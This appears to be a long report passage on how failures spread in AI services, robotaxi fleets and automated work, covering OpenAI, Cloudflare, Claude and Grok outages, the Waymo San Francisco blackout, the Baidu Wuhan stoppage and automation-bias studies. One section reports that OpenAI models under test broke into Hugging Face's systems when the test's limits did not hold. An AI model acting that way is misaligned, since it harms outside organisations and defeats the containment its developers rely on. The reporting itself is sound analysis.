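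The first alerts came at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. By 3:16, when customers began to notice, engineers knew the cause. The fix was to remove the tool, but that command had to go through the control planes, which were too overloaded to accept it. The engineers simultaneously shrank some clusters, blocked new requests to the control planes and gave the control planes more servers, until they regained access. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38. Some clusters recovered slowly because their services all tried to download what they needed at the same time.

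OpenAI promised to roll out such changes in stages while monitoring both the services and the control planes. It also planned an emergency way for engineers to access overloaded control planes, tests in which engineers deliberately cause failures, and a redesign that would let the data plane run for longer without the control plane.

These measures would probably have done little about the next large outage, two weeks later. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024) traces it to a power failure in a cloud provider's data centre on 26 December. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but it needed the cloud provider's staff to switch a whole region over to them. ChatGPT took 7 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, longer than on 11 December.

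### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. About a fifth of all websites use it, according to ilert's *Cloudflare* (2025). When the network failed on 18 November 2025, visitors to many unrelated sites saw an error page, and ChatGPT was among the services affected.

The fault began in a system that distinguishes human visitors from bots. Its machine-learning model scores every request and needs a file listing the features to consider. A database query produces a new version of this file every five minutes, and the network distributes it everywhere within moments, so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot (Cloudflare, 2025).

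At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could see details of some previously hidden tables. The query that produced the model's feature file did not specify which set of tables to use. It had previously returned details of only one set, but now it returned both, filling the file with duplicates. The model normally uses about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. When a file with more than 200 features arrived, the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

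The permission change worked as intended, and the query had worked as long as the second set of tables was hidden. Testing either one alone could easily have missed the problem.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the same file harmed the two groups differently. Sites on the new version returned errors, while sites on the old version stayed up but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero. A site that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people.

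The engineers were slow to find the cause, partly because the network kept recovering. The permission change was reaching the database's servers gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which server produced it. Errors rose and fell every few minutes, which looked more like an attack than a bug. Then Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down too. This turned out to be a coincidence, but it persuaded some engineers that an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

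An automated test detected trouble at 11:31. At 13:05 the engineers reduced the impact by routing two internal services around the failing software. They did not focus on replacing the file until 13:37, and most traffic returned at 14:30, after they had distributed an earlier version. The page where customers log in and manage their settings failed from 11:30 to 13:10. It failed again from 14:40 to about 15:30 because a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded it. Customers who wanted to route their visitors around Cloudflare may therefore have been unable to do so for much of the outage.

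The outage was a common-cause failure for the websites, since none of them made another fail. Inside Cloudflare, it was a cascade that spread from a database through a file to the traffic software, then to storage and login. The tools for recording errors added to the problem by using so much processing time that they slowed other responses.

Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from outside the company. It also planned to add more switches for turning off a single feature across the whole network, and to limit the resources that error reports can use. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, records another Cloudflare outage on 5 December, less than three weeks later.

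### OpenAI, 25 July 2026

At about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time on 25 July 2026, some users became unable to log in to ChatGPT, OpenAI's API or the coding tool Codex. According to OpenAI (2026), a configuration update had changed how requests were routed in a way that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, so logins, conversations and image generation failed.

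Engineers restored the old configuration, and service recovered by about 2:50. They should then have been able to block the faulty version from being installed again, but an unnoticed bug in the deployment system kept the block from working properly. An automatic deployment reinstalled the faulty configuration, and users began to see errors again at about 4:24. The engineers repeated the repair, applied the correct block, and had everything working by 4:58.

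The first outage lasted 51 minutes and the second 34. Both were short by the standard of December 2024, because this time the engineers could reach the controls. During the hour and a half between them, every measure of the service would have looked healthy, but a danger remained in the program that decides what to install next. The engineers had reason to believe they had dealt with it.

OpenAI fixed the blocking bug and said it was working to check new configurations against the versions of the services that must use them. It also said it would extend testing and monitoring to catch problems before a change reaches all users. OpenAI had made a similar promise in December 2024. The two accounts do not show whether the earlier improvements did not cover this kind of configuration or covered it and failed. In a later incident, OpenAI again traced failed logins to two incompatible configurations,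 and promised to make rollbacks themselves more gradual.

Automation caused a second wave of failures in another outage that July, which began with maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers. OpenAI reports that the maintenance disrupted network traffic, and that the supplier's automatic defences against attacks then switched on in more regions and discarded legitimate traffic. The supplier had reversed the maintenance change by about 11:26 a.m., but services did not all recover until 2:26 p.m., after OpenAI's engineers worked with the supplier to lift the defences. OpenAI needed the supplier's help with both the fault and the automation, whereas on 25 July one company controlled the fault and the automation that revived it.

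### Three services on one morning, 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all began to fail within 80 minutes. The following times come from the companies' status pages and statements, as collected by news outlets and outage trackers:

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | Errors begin in several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and for developers |
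| 6:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause |
| 7:17 | Cursor, a coding tool, reports errors in the Claude models it offers |
| 7:43 | A routing error makes ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users |
| 7:58 | OpenAI begins investigating errors in ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 8:25 | Anthropic reports that only two models are still affected |
| 9:16 | Claude recovers |
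| 9:31 | Cursor recovers |
| 9:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI declares Grok restored |

The length of the overlap depends on how one reads OpenAI's records. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, puts it at 93 minutes, measured from the start of the routing error to Claude's recovery, but OpenAI fixed that error after 34 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a further period of errors at OpenAI, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) dates the incident on OpenAI's status page from 7:58 to 9:55. The longer period may reflect a second fault or a longer record of the first.

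The companies' explanations were brief. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center", as quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). It apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them or say what had gone wrong in Memphis. Elon Musk wrote that the company was taking corrective action but gave no details. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and, according to Xinhua, later attributed Claude's outage to an infrastructure issue. OpenAI gave WIRED the times of its routing error and did not mention an outside cause.

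### Anthropic's computers in Memphis

SpaceXAI owns two large AI data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use the full capacity of the first, equivalent to about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses this site to serve Claude to customers. The second site is about four times as large, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users.

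The arrangement's cost suggests that Anthropic relies on it heavily. Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, according to its October filing for a stock-market listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

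Anthropic has other suppliers, so losing Memphis would not necessarily stop Claude. But it has little spare compute. Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that customer demand exceeds the available compute, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic could presumably move machines from research to serving customers, since it manages all its compute as one shared resource and less than a third of its compute spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026. The switch would probably take some time, and customers would see errors in the meantime.

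### Shared facility, moving users or coincidence

The most likely reason Claude and Grok failed together is that they shared a facility. Their failures began seven minutes apart, Anthropic rents computers in Memphis, and SpaceXAI acknowledged that the Memphis outage had affected partners. The failed site may have been Colossus 2, because Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as a user of that site but not of Colossus 1. Wayt and Pau had already reported reliability problems with SpaceXAI's temporary power and cooling equipment in *xAI’s Fast, Cheap Data Center Build-Out Has Hidden Costs*.

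Other details are consistent with this explanation but add little to it. Claude's errors came first, but a few minutes' difference could easily reflect how quickly each company detected the trouble. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but gives a start time for Claude that is seven minutes earlier. An AI-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that customers received messages saying Claude was overloaded. The loss of a data centre would produce such messages, but so would a sudden rise in demand. Claude's models also recovered at different times, and before Grok did. This would be expected if Anthropic was moving work to other sites, but it is equally consistent with an ordinary repair.

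The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. In Wu's registry, Anthropic had 303 developer disruptions in about 15,600 hours, or one every 51 hours. The chance that one would begin within seven minutes of a given moment, before or after, is about 1 in 220. But Grok failed many times, and if it had as many disruptions as OpenAI (175), chance alone would produce about 0.8 pairs of disruptions starting this close together in 22 months. SpaceXAI's apology and the lease are therefore stronger evidence than the timing. Without them, it would be reasonable to guess that the timing was a coincidence.

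A failure in Memphis does not readily explain what happened to ChatGPT, because Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as a user of either site. WIRED reports that Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure recorded no outages that day, which counts against a failure at a major cloud or network company that all three AI companies depend on. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* adds Google Cloud to the list and quotes Cloudflare's statement that its services were operating normally. A failure at a smaller shared supplier remains possible, though no company has mentioned one.

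ITPro also reports a theory, circulated on X, that users of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT when those services went down and overloaded it. This would be a cascade of the kind Google describes, but between companies instead of groups of servers. Users of Google's Gemini also reported slow replies on 3 September, perhaps because people were trying every chatbot they knew. Something similar may have happened before. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes an earlier morning when ChatGPT and Claude were down and a surge in requests left the search service Perplexity without enough capacity.

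OpenAI's explanation does not support the theory, because a routing error sends requests to the wrong place no matter how many there are. OpenAI also fixed the error at 8:17, while both rivals were still having trouble and their users still had a reason to turn to ChatGPT. But both explanations could be true. In an earlier incident, OpenAI found that a routing change had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, which then failed from overload. Extra visitors would make such a mistake worse, and could also help explain why errors continued until 9:55. Hourly counts of ChatGPT's visitors would help settle the question, but OpenAI did not give any in its statements that day.

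Coincidence is a plausible explanation for the ChatGPT disruption. Over 22 months, OpenAI had a developer disruption about every 89 hours, and Anthropic's disruptions totaled 838 hours. By chance alone, about nine OpenAI disruptions should have begun during one at Anthropic. Busy weekday mornings, when companies tend to change their software and demand rises, would make such overlaps more common. Anthropic had also dealt with errors in another model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 5:37 to 5:56 that same morning, according to IsDown (2026). Cloudflare's engineers mistook a coincidence for part of an attack even though they had full access to their own records.

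It is well established that the Memphis outage took down Grok and affected at least one partner, that Anthropic runs Claude partly on computers in Memphis, and that Claude's failure spread to Cursor. Cursor blamed "an upstream Anthropic issue" in the notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026). The Memphis outage probably caused Claude's failure too, but this is unconfirmed, and only Anthropic or SpaceXAI can say for certain. Nothing the three companies published that day connects ChatGPT's failure with those of Grok and Claude. OpenAI has since published a write-up of its own incident.

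For customers, the link between Claude and Grok matters most. Suppose the retailer in the refund example had used Claude, with Grok as its fallback. The two models may depend on the same buildings, although they come from competing companies and their names and prices don't suggest a connection. For more than two and a half hours, the retailer could not have answered refund requests automatically. ChatGPT would have been a better fallback for most of the first 80 minutes, and an employee with a web form would have been better than ChatGPT.

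### Access that spreads without an outage

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This failure differed from the outages because the models' access spread. Testing normally keeps any harm inside the company while the developer learns what a model will do. Here, the harm reached an organisation that was not running the test.

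A failure like this can spread while every service keeps working, so a monitor that counts errors and slow replies, like those that alerted OpenAI and Cloudflare, may show nothing unusual during a break-in. Loose coupling protects against outages but offers little protection against break-ins. A company that could manage for a week without another company's services can still be broken into by the other company's software within minutes.

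Recovery from a break-in is also harder to confirm. Engineers know an outage is over when requests succeed, but after a break-in they have to work out what the intruder read or changed and replace any passwords and keys it might have copied. A break-in at a company like Hugging Face does not by itself mean that anyone altered the files it hosts, but someone has to check them because users download them to build products.

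When a model under test causes a breach at another organisation, the developer has the record of what its models did, and the victim has the record of what happened on its own machines. Investigators need both to reconstruct the whole path. In the Drift thefts of 2025, investigators were tracing stolen tokens that people had used on purpose. When a model under test is responsible, they also have to find out what it was instructed to do and why the limits on the test did not hold.

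### Mechanisms, frequencies and unpublished cases

Postmortems are the best available evidence of how failures spread. They record details that incident counts leave out, such as how a cache hid OpenAI's mistake until it had spread nearly everywhere, and how engineers who knew the cause within minutes could not get into the system to remove it. They also show that theory applies to real systems. For example, Cloudflare's login page failed the second time from the kind of backlog and retries that the queueing models describe. Comparing postmortems can also show whether a promised repair prevented a similar failure, as with OpenAI's configuration changes.

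Detailed postmortems are poor evidence of how often each kind of failure occurs. Those for the failures of December 2024, November 2025 and 25 July 2026 all begin with a change made by the company's own engineers. In Wu's registry, faulty deployments and configuration changes account for only a fifth of the disruptions with a stated cause, and few status reports include a cause. A company may find it easier to write in detail about a mistake it made and repaired itself than about one involving a contracted supplier. If so, someone who read only postmortems would overestimate how many outages begin with a bad update and underestimate how many begin in another company's data centre.

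Companies also rarely publish the failures they contained. Most incidents in Microsoft's internal records stayed within a single endpoint, and few outsiders would have read about them. If a slow rollout stops a bad change at the first cluster, there is usually no postmortem, although the case would be useful evidence that slow rollouts work. Published cases therefore show many ways containment can fail, but not what share of failures it stops.

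Even a candid postmortem usually covers only the effects within the company that wrote it. Cloudflare lists the effects on its own products, but not what happened to the shops, clinics or software companies whose sites went down. Cursor's brief notice is a rare public record of the next step in a failure's spread, and Cursor's customers would have to describe the step after that. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clearly established cause, companies cannot assess how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely a failure is to recur. Legal duties to disclose incidents could bring more cases to light, but each report would have to name the suppliers involved for anyone to connect it to the others.

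## How failures spread in embodied robots and robot fleets

A broken robot is usually in plain view, unlike a broken server in a distant data center. People nearby can see what the robot has hit or blocked, and sometimes they can intervene. This is one reason to expect that a robot's failure will spread less because it has a body.

### The case for a body

A robot can directly harm only what it reaches. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that a driverless taxi in San Francisco drove over a lit firework and caught fire on 4 July 2026. The fire endangered anyone near that car but could not spread to a car across town.

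People at the scene can also intervene, an option that customers of a failed AI service don't have. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the city's firefighters deal with a driverless car in their way. They try to direct it with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can hand over control so the firefighters can move it themselves.

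Robots also tend to have problems one at a time, because a dirty camera or a flat tyre affects only one machine. Suppose a company runs 800 cars and each needs a remote helper 1% of the time, so on average eight need help at once. If their problems are independent, the chance that more than 20 need help at once is only about 1 in 10,000, so 20 helpers would almost always be enough.

Cars in a fleet share software, maps and helpers, so their problems are not always independent. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo issued a software recall because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). A mistake in a shared driving program can appear wherever the fleet meets the same situation. Later that month, a power cut put hundreds of Waymo's cars in the same situation at once.

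### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote helper that it is safe to go, and they wait until the answer comes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the helper sends advice rather than driving the car, which then usually proceeds by itself.

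Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But the blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests. Answers came late, and some cars stayed where they were, adding to the congestion. The times below come from the city's records and Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

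| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power, and 911 dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
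| 5:28 | City staff call the hotline about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew on its way to another fire |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

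Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. That figure counts stops, an average of almost two per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled cars.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. It is unclear how serious the delays were, because this figure counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one and Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car up for two minutes. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. SFMTA found records of at least four incidents in which first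 responders moved driverless cars.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, holding up one vehicle for 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff kept these records to run emergency services, so many incidents are probably missing. The blackout also caused much of the disruption. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars.

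Waymo's explanation is incomplete. The 7,000 crossings average about 11 a minute over the 11 hours from noon. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators in March 2026 for about 3,000 cars nationwide. With that many operators, even if every crossing had produced a request, each operator would have received one about every six or seven minutes. The requests may have come in a much shorter burst, or each may have taken a long time to answer, but Waymo has not published the number of requests or the response times.

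Other causes may have contributed. Experts quoted by Axios suspected that the blackout had interrupted the mobile network that connects the cars to their helpers. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that the cars might have rejected the helpers' advice, or that the software that sorts and assigns requests might have handled a backlog badly. Waymo's filing mentions neither a lost connection nor rejected advice.

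### Why stopping works for one car and not for hundreds

When a single self-driving car can't determine how to proceed, stopping is often a good fallback. A stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, other drivers can usually get round it, and a helper normally answers quickly. But if hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, there can be too few helpers to respond, and the cars can block roads that rescuers need.

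The imaginary fleet with 20 helpers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose each request takes a helper one minute, and a blackout makes every car ask for help after each ten minutes of driving. With 200 cars, there are 20 requests a minute and the helpers can just keep up. With 400 cars, the helpers still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes and spends half that time standing still. In general, if *N* cars share helpers who can answer *m* requests a minute, and each car drives for *d* minutes between requests, the wait in an overloaded system is about

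*N*/*m* − *d*

| Cars in the blackout | Wait per request | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About a minute | About 20 |
| 400 | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 800 | 30 minutes | 600 |

Doubling the fleet from 400 to 800 cars triples the wait. The company could avoid this by employing 80 helpers, but on a normal day about 72 would have nothing to do. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation requests out of caution early in the service, and that the approach had worked in smaller outages.

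Stopped cars can make matters worse by blocking one another, which the formula does not account for. Smith noticed this happening with some Waymo cars. In such a jam, answering requests in order of arrival may achieve little, because a car with permission to go can still be stuck behind one without it. Smith argues that clearing the jam may require treating the cars as parts of one system and freeing particular ones first.

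The overload also reached Waymo's emergency hotline. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to send a text.

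Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, but after requests surged, the company took almost an hour to suspend service. The suspension did not clear the streets at once, because cars still had to find somewhere to park or cross more dark junctions to reach their depots. This may be why the city's reports peaked after 6 p.m. A fleet therefore has to start leaving the road while most of its cars can still move.

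Smith objects to how the industry defines a safe stop. Its standard classification reserves "level 4" for vehicles that can reach a "minimal risk condition" without a person's help, and he wants the standard to set minimum requirements for that condition. If a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3, which relies on a person to take over, may be the better label.

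### What changed after the blackout

Waymo told the regulator that it had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff could respond sooner. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, a director at Waymo, as saying that cars in a regional outage would not need to contact a helper at dark signals.

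This removes the bottleneck but also a safety check. If the message is wrong or a junction is unusually dangerous, many cars may go ahead when they should have asked. The company has to weigh a small chance of a collision at each junction against a near-certain traffic jam.

California's new requirements mostly concern emergency crews. Since 1 July 2026, operators have had to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. Lawmakers had passed the 30-second rule in 2024, before the blackout. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that a law signed in September 2026 will require companies, from July 2028, to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. They will also have to send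 technicians to immobilised cars and, during a fleet-wide failure, tell local governments at once where their cars are. A city can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

Communications capacity will help only if enough people are available to answer. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want additional permits for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. San Francisco also asked for obligations that increase with fleet size. The waiting-time formula supports this, because a company that passes every test with 200 cars can still fail with 400.

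Waymo's record since then is mixed. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo acted sooner when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, reducing its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m., as The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports. The entry describes only two disabled or obstructing cars in the city. A flood is a different test from a blackout, but Waymo's response was much closer to what Koopman had recommended.

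### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In San Francisco, the cars stopped at different times, and most of them moved again. In Wuhan, China, more than a hundred robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service froze at the same time, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) puts the start at 8:57 p.m. Some cars stopped on elevated roads and expressways, and there were minor collisions. Police reported no injuries.

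The robotaxis' doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step into heavy traffic and called the police, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. One man spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road while lorries passed on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that his calls through the car's screen kept cutting off.

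Police suspected a system failure. One passenger said that customer service had blamed the network, and someone in the industry suggested that the cars had detected a problem and stopped as a precaution. These accounts could all be true, since a lost connection can trigger a safety stop. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) calls the stoppage a large-scale cloud failure but says that Baidu had still not published the cause five months later. The simultaneous stop points to a common-cause failure, but only Baidu's records could show which shared component was responsible.

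The consequences spread to Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, which said their services were operating normally. China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, which prevented all operators from adding robotaxis or expanding to new cities, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China had resumed issuing permits by late July. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly outlying districts with simpler traffic.

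### A fault delivered by update

A remote update can put a new fault into thousands of vehicles within hours. On 23 October 2021, Tesla began sending customers a new test version of its driver-assistance software. According to Tesla's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the update could interrupt communication between two chips in the car. The software could then misjudge the movement of other vehicles, give false collision warnings and brake suddenly. The problem arose when a car woke from certain standby modes, so a test on a car that was already running could miss it.

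Drivers began reporting false warnings the next day. Tesla stopped the rollout, returned some cars to the previous version and turned off automatic emergency braking in others. It then distributed a corrected version. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles, and nearly all of them had the correction within a week. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The connection spread both the fault and the repair. A recall to garages would have taken far longer, but a fault installed in garages would also have spread more slowly, giving the company time to notice it. The fault was more dangerous because it affected physical vehicles, and a car that acts on a false warning may brake in front of a lorry. As with online services, a company can reduce the risk by updating a few vehicles first, provided those vehicles encounter the conditions that trigger the fault.

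### Robots that compute over a network

Engineers were moving computation out of robots long before robotaxis existed. In the 1990s, Masayuki Inaba and colleagues at the University of Tokyo built "remote-brained" robots, whose bodies communicated by radio with a larger computer elsewhere. James Kuffner, then at Google, introduced the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. Around the same time, a European project called RoboEarth began building an online database of maps, object descriptions and instructions that different robots could share.

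In 2015, Kehoe, Patil and colleagues published *A Survey of Research on Cloud Robotics and Automation*, applying the term to any robot or automation system that relies on data or code from a network. They expected such robots to benefit from large collections of data, extra computing power, learning shared between machines, and human help on demand. A robot that does its computing elsewhere can also be lighter and cheaper, and its battery may last longer.

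Relying on a network also adds delay. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a decision to brake for a child cannot safely wait for a distant computer. Designers therefore tend to keep urgent decisions on board and use the network for maps, training and unusual questions. Waymo's cars, for example, steer and brake by themselves and request help only when their software has low confidence in what to do.

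Yet the blackout stopped some of them, because they needed an answer before they could move. The distinction between using AI to build something and using it to run something applies here too. A fleet that downloads new maps overnight can miss a night without much trouble, but a car that needs permission at a junction is tightly coupled to its helper, even if all its driving computers are on board. An engineer can test how much a robot depends on its connection by cutting the link in different situations and seeing whether the robot finishes its task, reaches a safe place or stops where it is.

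### What comes from the body and what from the connection

A robot that works alone can have the same body as one in a fleet, so comparing them helps separate the effects of the body from the effects of belonging to a fleet.

| | Robot working alone | Connected fleet | Networked AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many fail together | Usually one | Up to every robot that shares the fault | Up to every product that uses the service |
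| Direct harm | Near the robot | Near each robot, at many places at once | In whatever the customers' products control |
| What happens when it stops | It takes up space | Many robots take up space and may block each other | Requests fail or wait |
| Recovery | Someone repairs or moves it | A remote fix for some, a tow truck for others | Mostly remote |
| Evidence of the cause | The robot and the scene | The scene, plus the operator's records | The operator's records |

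The number of robots that fail together depends mainly on what they share. A shared network connection can carry a faulty update to all of them or make them compete for the same helpers, and having a body doesn't protect them from either problem. Robots that have never been online can also fail together if they share an environment. For example, if they run identical software, they may all stop at the first dark traffic light they reach.

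A robot's body determines where a failure does harm and what recovery requires. OpenAI's engineers could restore a service by reversing a configuration change, but a car without power stays in the road until someone moves it. A fleet can therefore take longer to recover than the fault itself lasted, especially if the stopped cars block the crews sent to fetch them.

Failures are easier to notice when a system has a physical body. San Francisco could count incidents from residents' calls and firefighters' reports without waiting for Waymo's data. Finding the cause is harder, because an inspector standing beside a stalled car in Wuhan could have examined its brakes and cameras but not the systems it shared with a hundred other cars.

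## Studies and accident reports on people working closely with machines

Waymo's remote staff had little to do on an ordinary day but were overloaded during the blackout. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of job in chemical plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who automate a job because they consider people unreliable still leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and the automation takes away the practice people need to do them well.

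### The tasks that automation leaves

An operator in an automated plant has to watch the machinery and take over if it fails. Bainbridge thought automation made both jobs harder. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

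The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency has to act before developing that feel.

People cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct, much as OpenAI's cache hid the failing control planes in December 2024. Bainbridge therefore wanted the failures of automatic systems to be obvious.

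Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because the person cannot repeat the computer's work at the same speed and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. If a failure could become dangerous within seconds, she thought the response had to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if an automatic response was impossible and the potential harm was unacceptable. Perrow reached a similar conclusion a year later.

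Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by examples and a few earlier studies. She also suspected that the automated plants of her time were benefiting from supervisors who had learned to do the work by hand, and whose successors would lack that experience. Researchers have since measured several of the effects she described, increasingly in people working with AI.

### Accepting a wrong answer

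Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion or to miss something the machine did not point out. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a strict way to measure the bias by counting the cases in which someone gives the right answer and then changes it after seeing the machine's wrong one. This leaves out mistakes the person would have made anyway.

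The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
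|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The harm in practice depends on how often the machine is wrong. If the rates in the table stayed the same, inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time with a machine that was wrong in 30% of cases, as in the experiment, and about 77% of the time with one that was wrong in 5%. But the rates might change, because people who rarely see a wrong suggestion may check less carefully, as Bainbridge expected.

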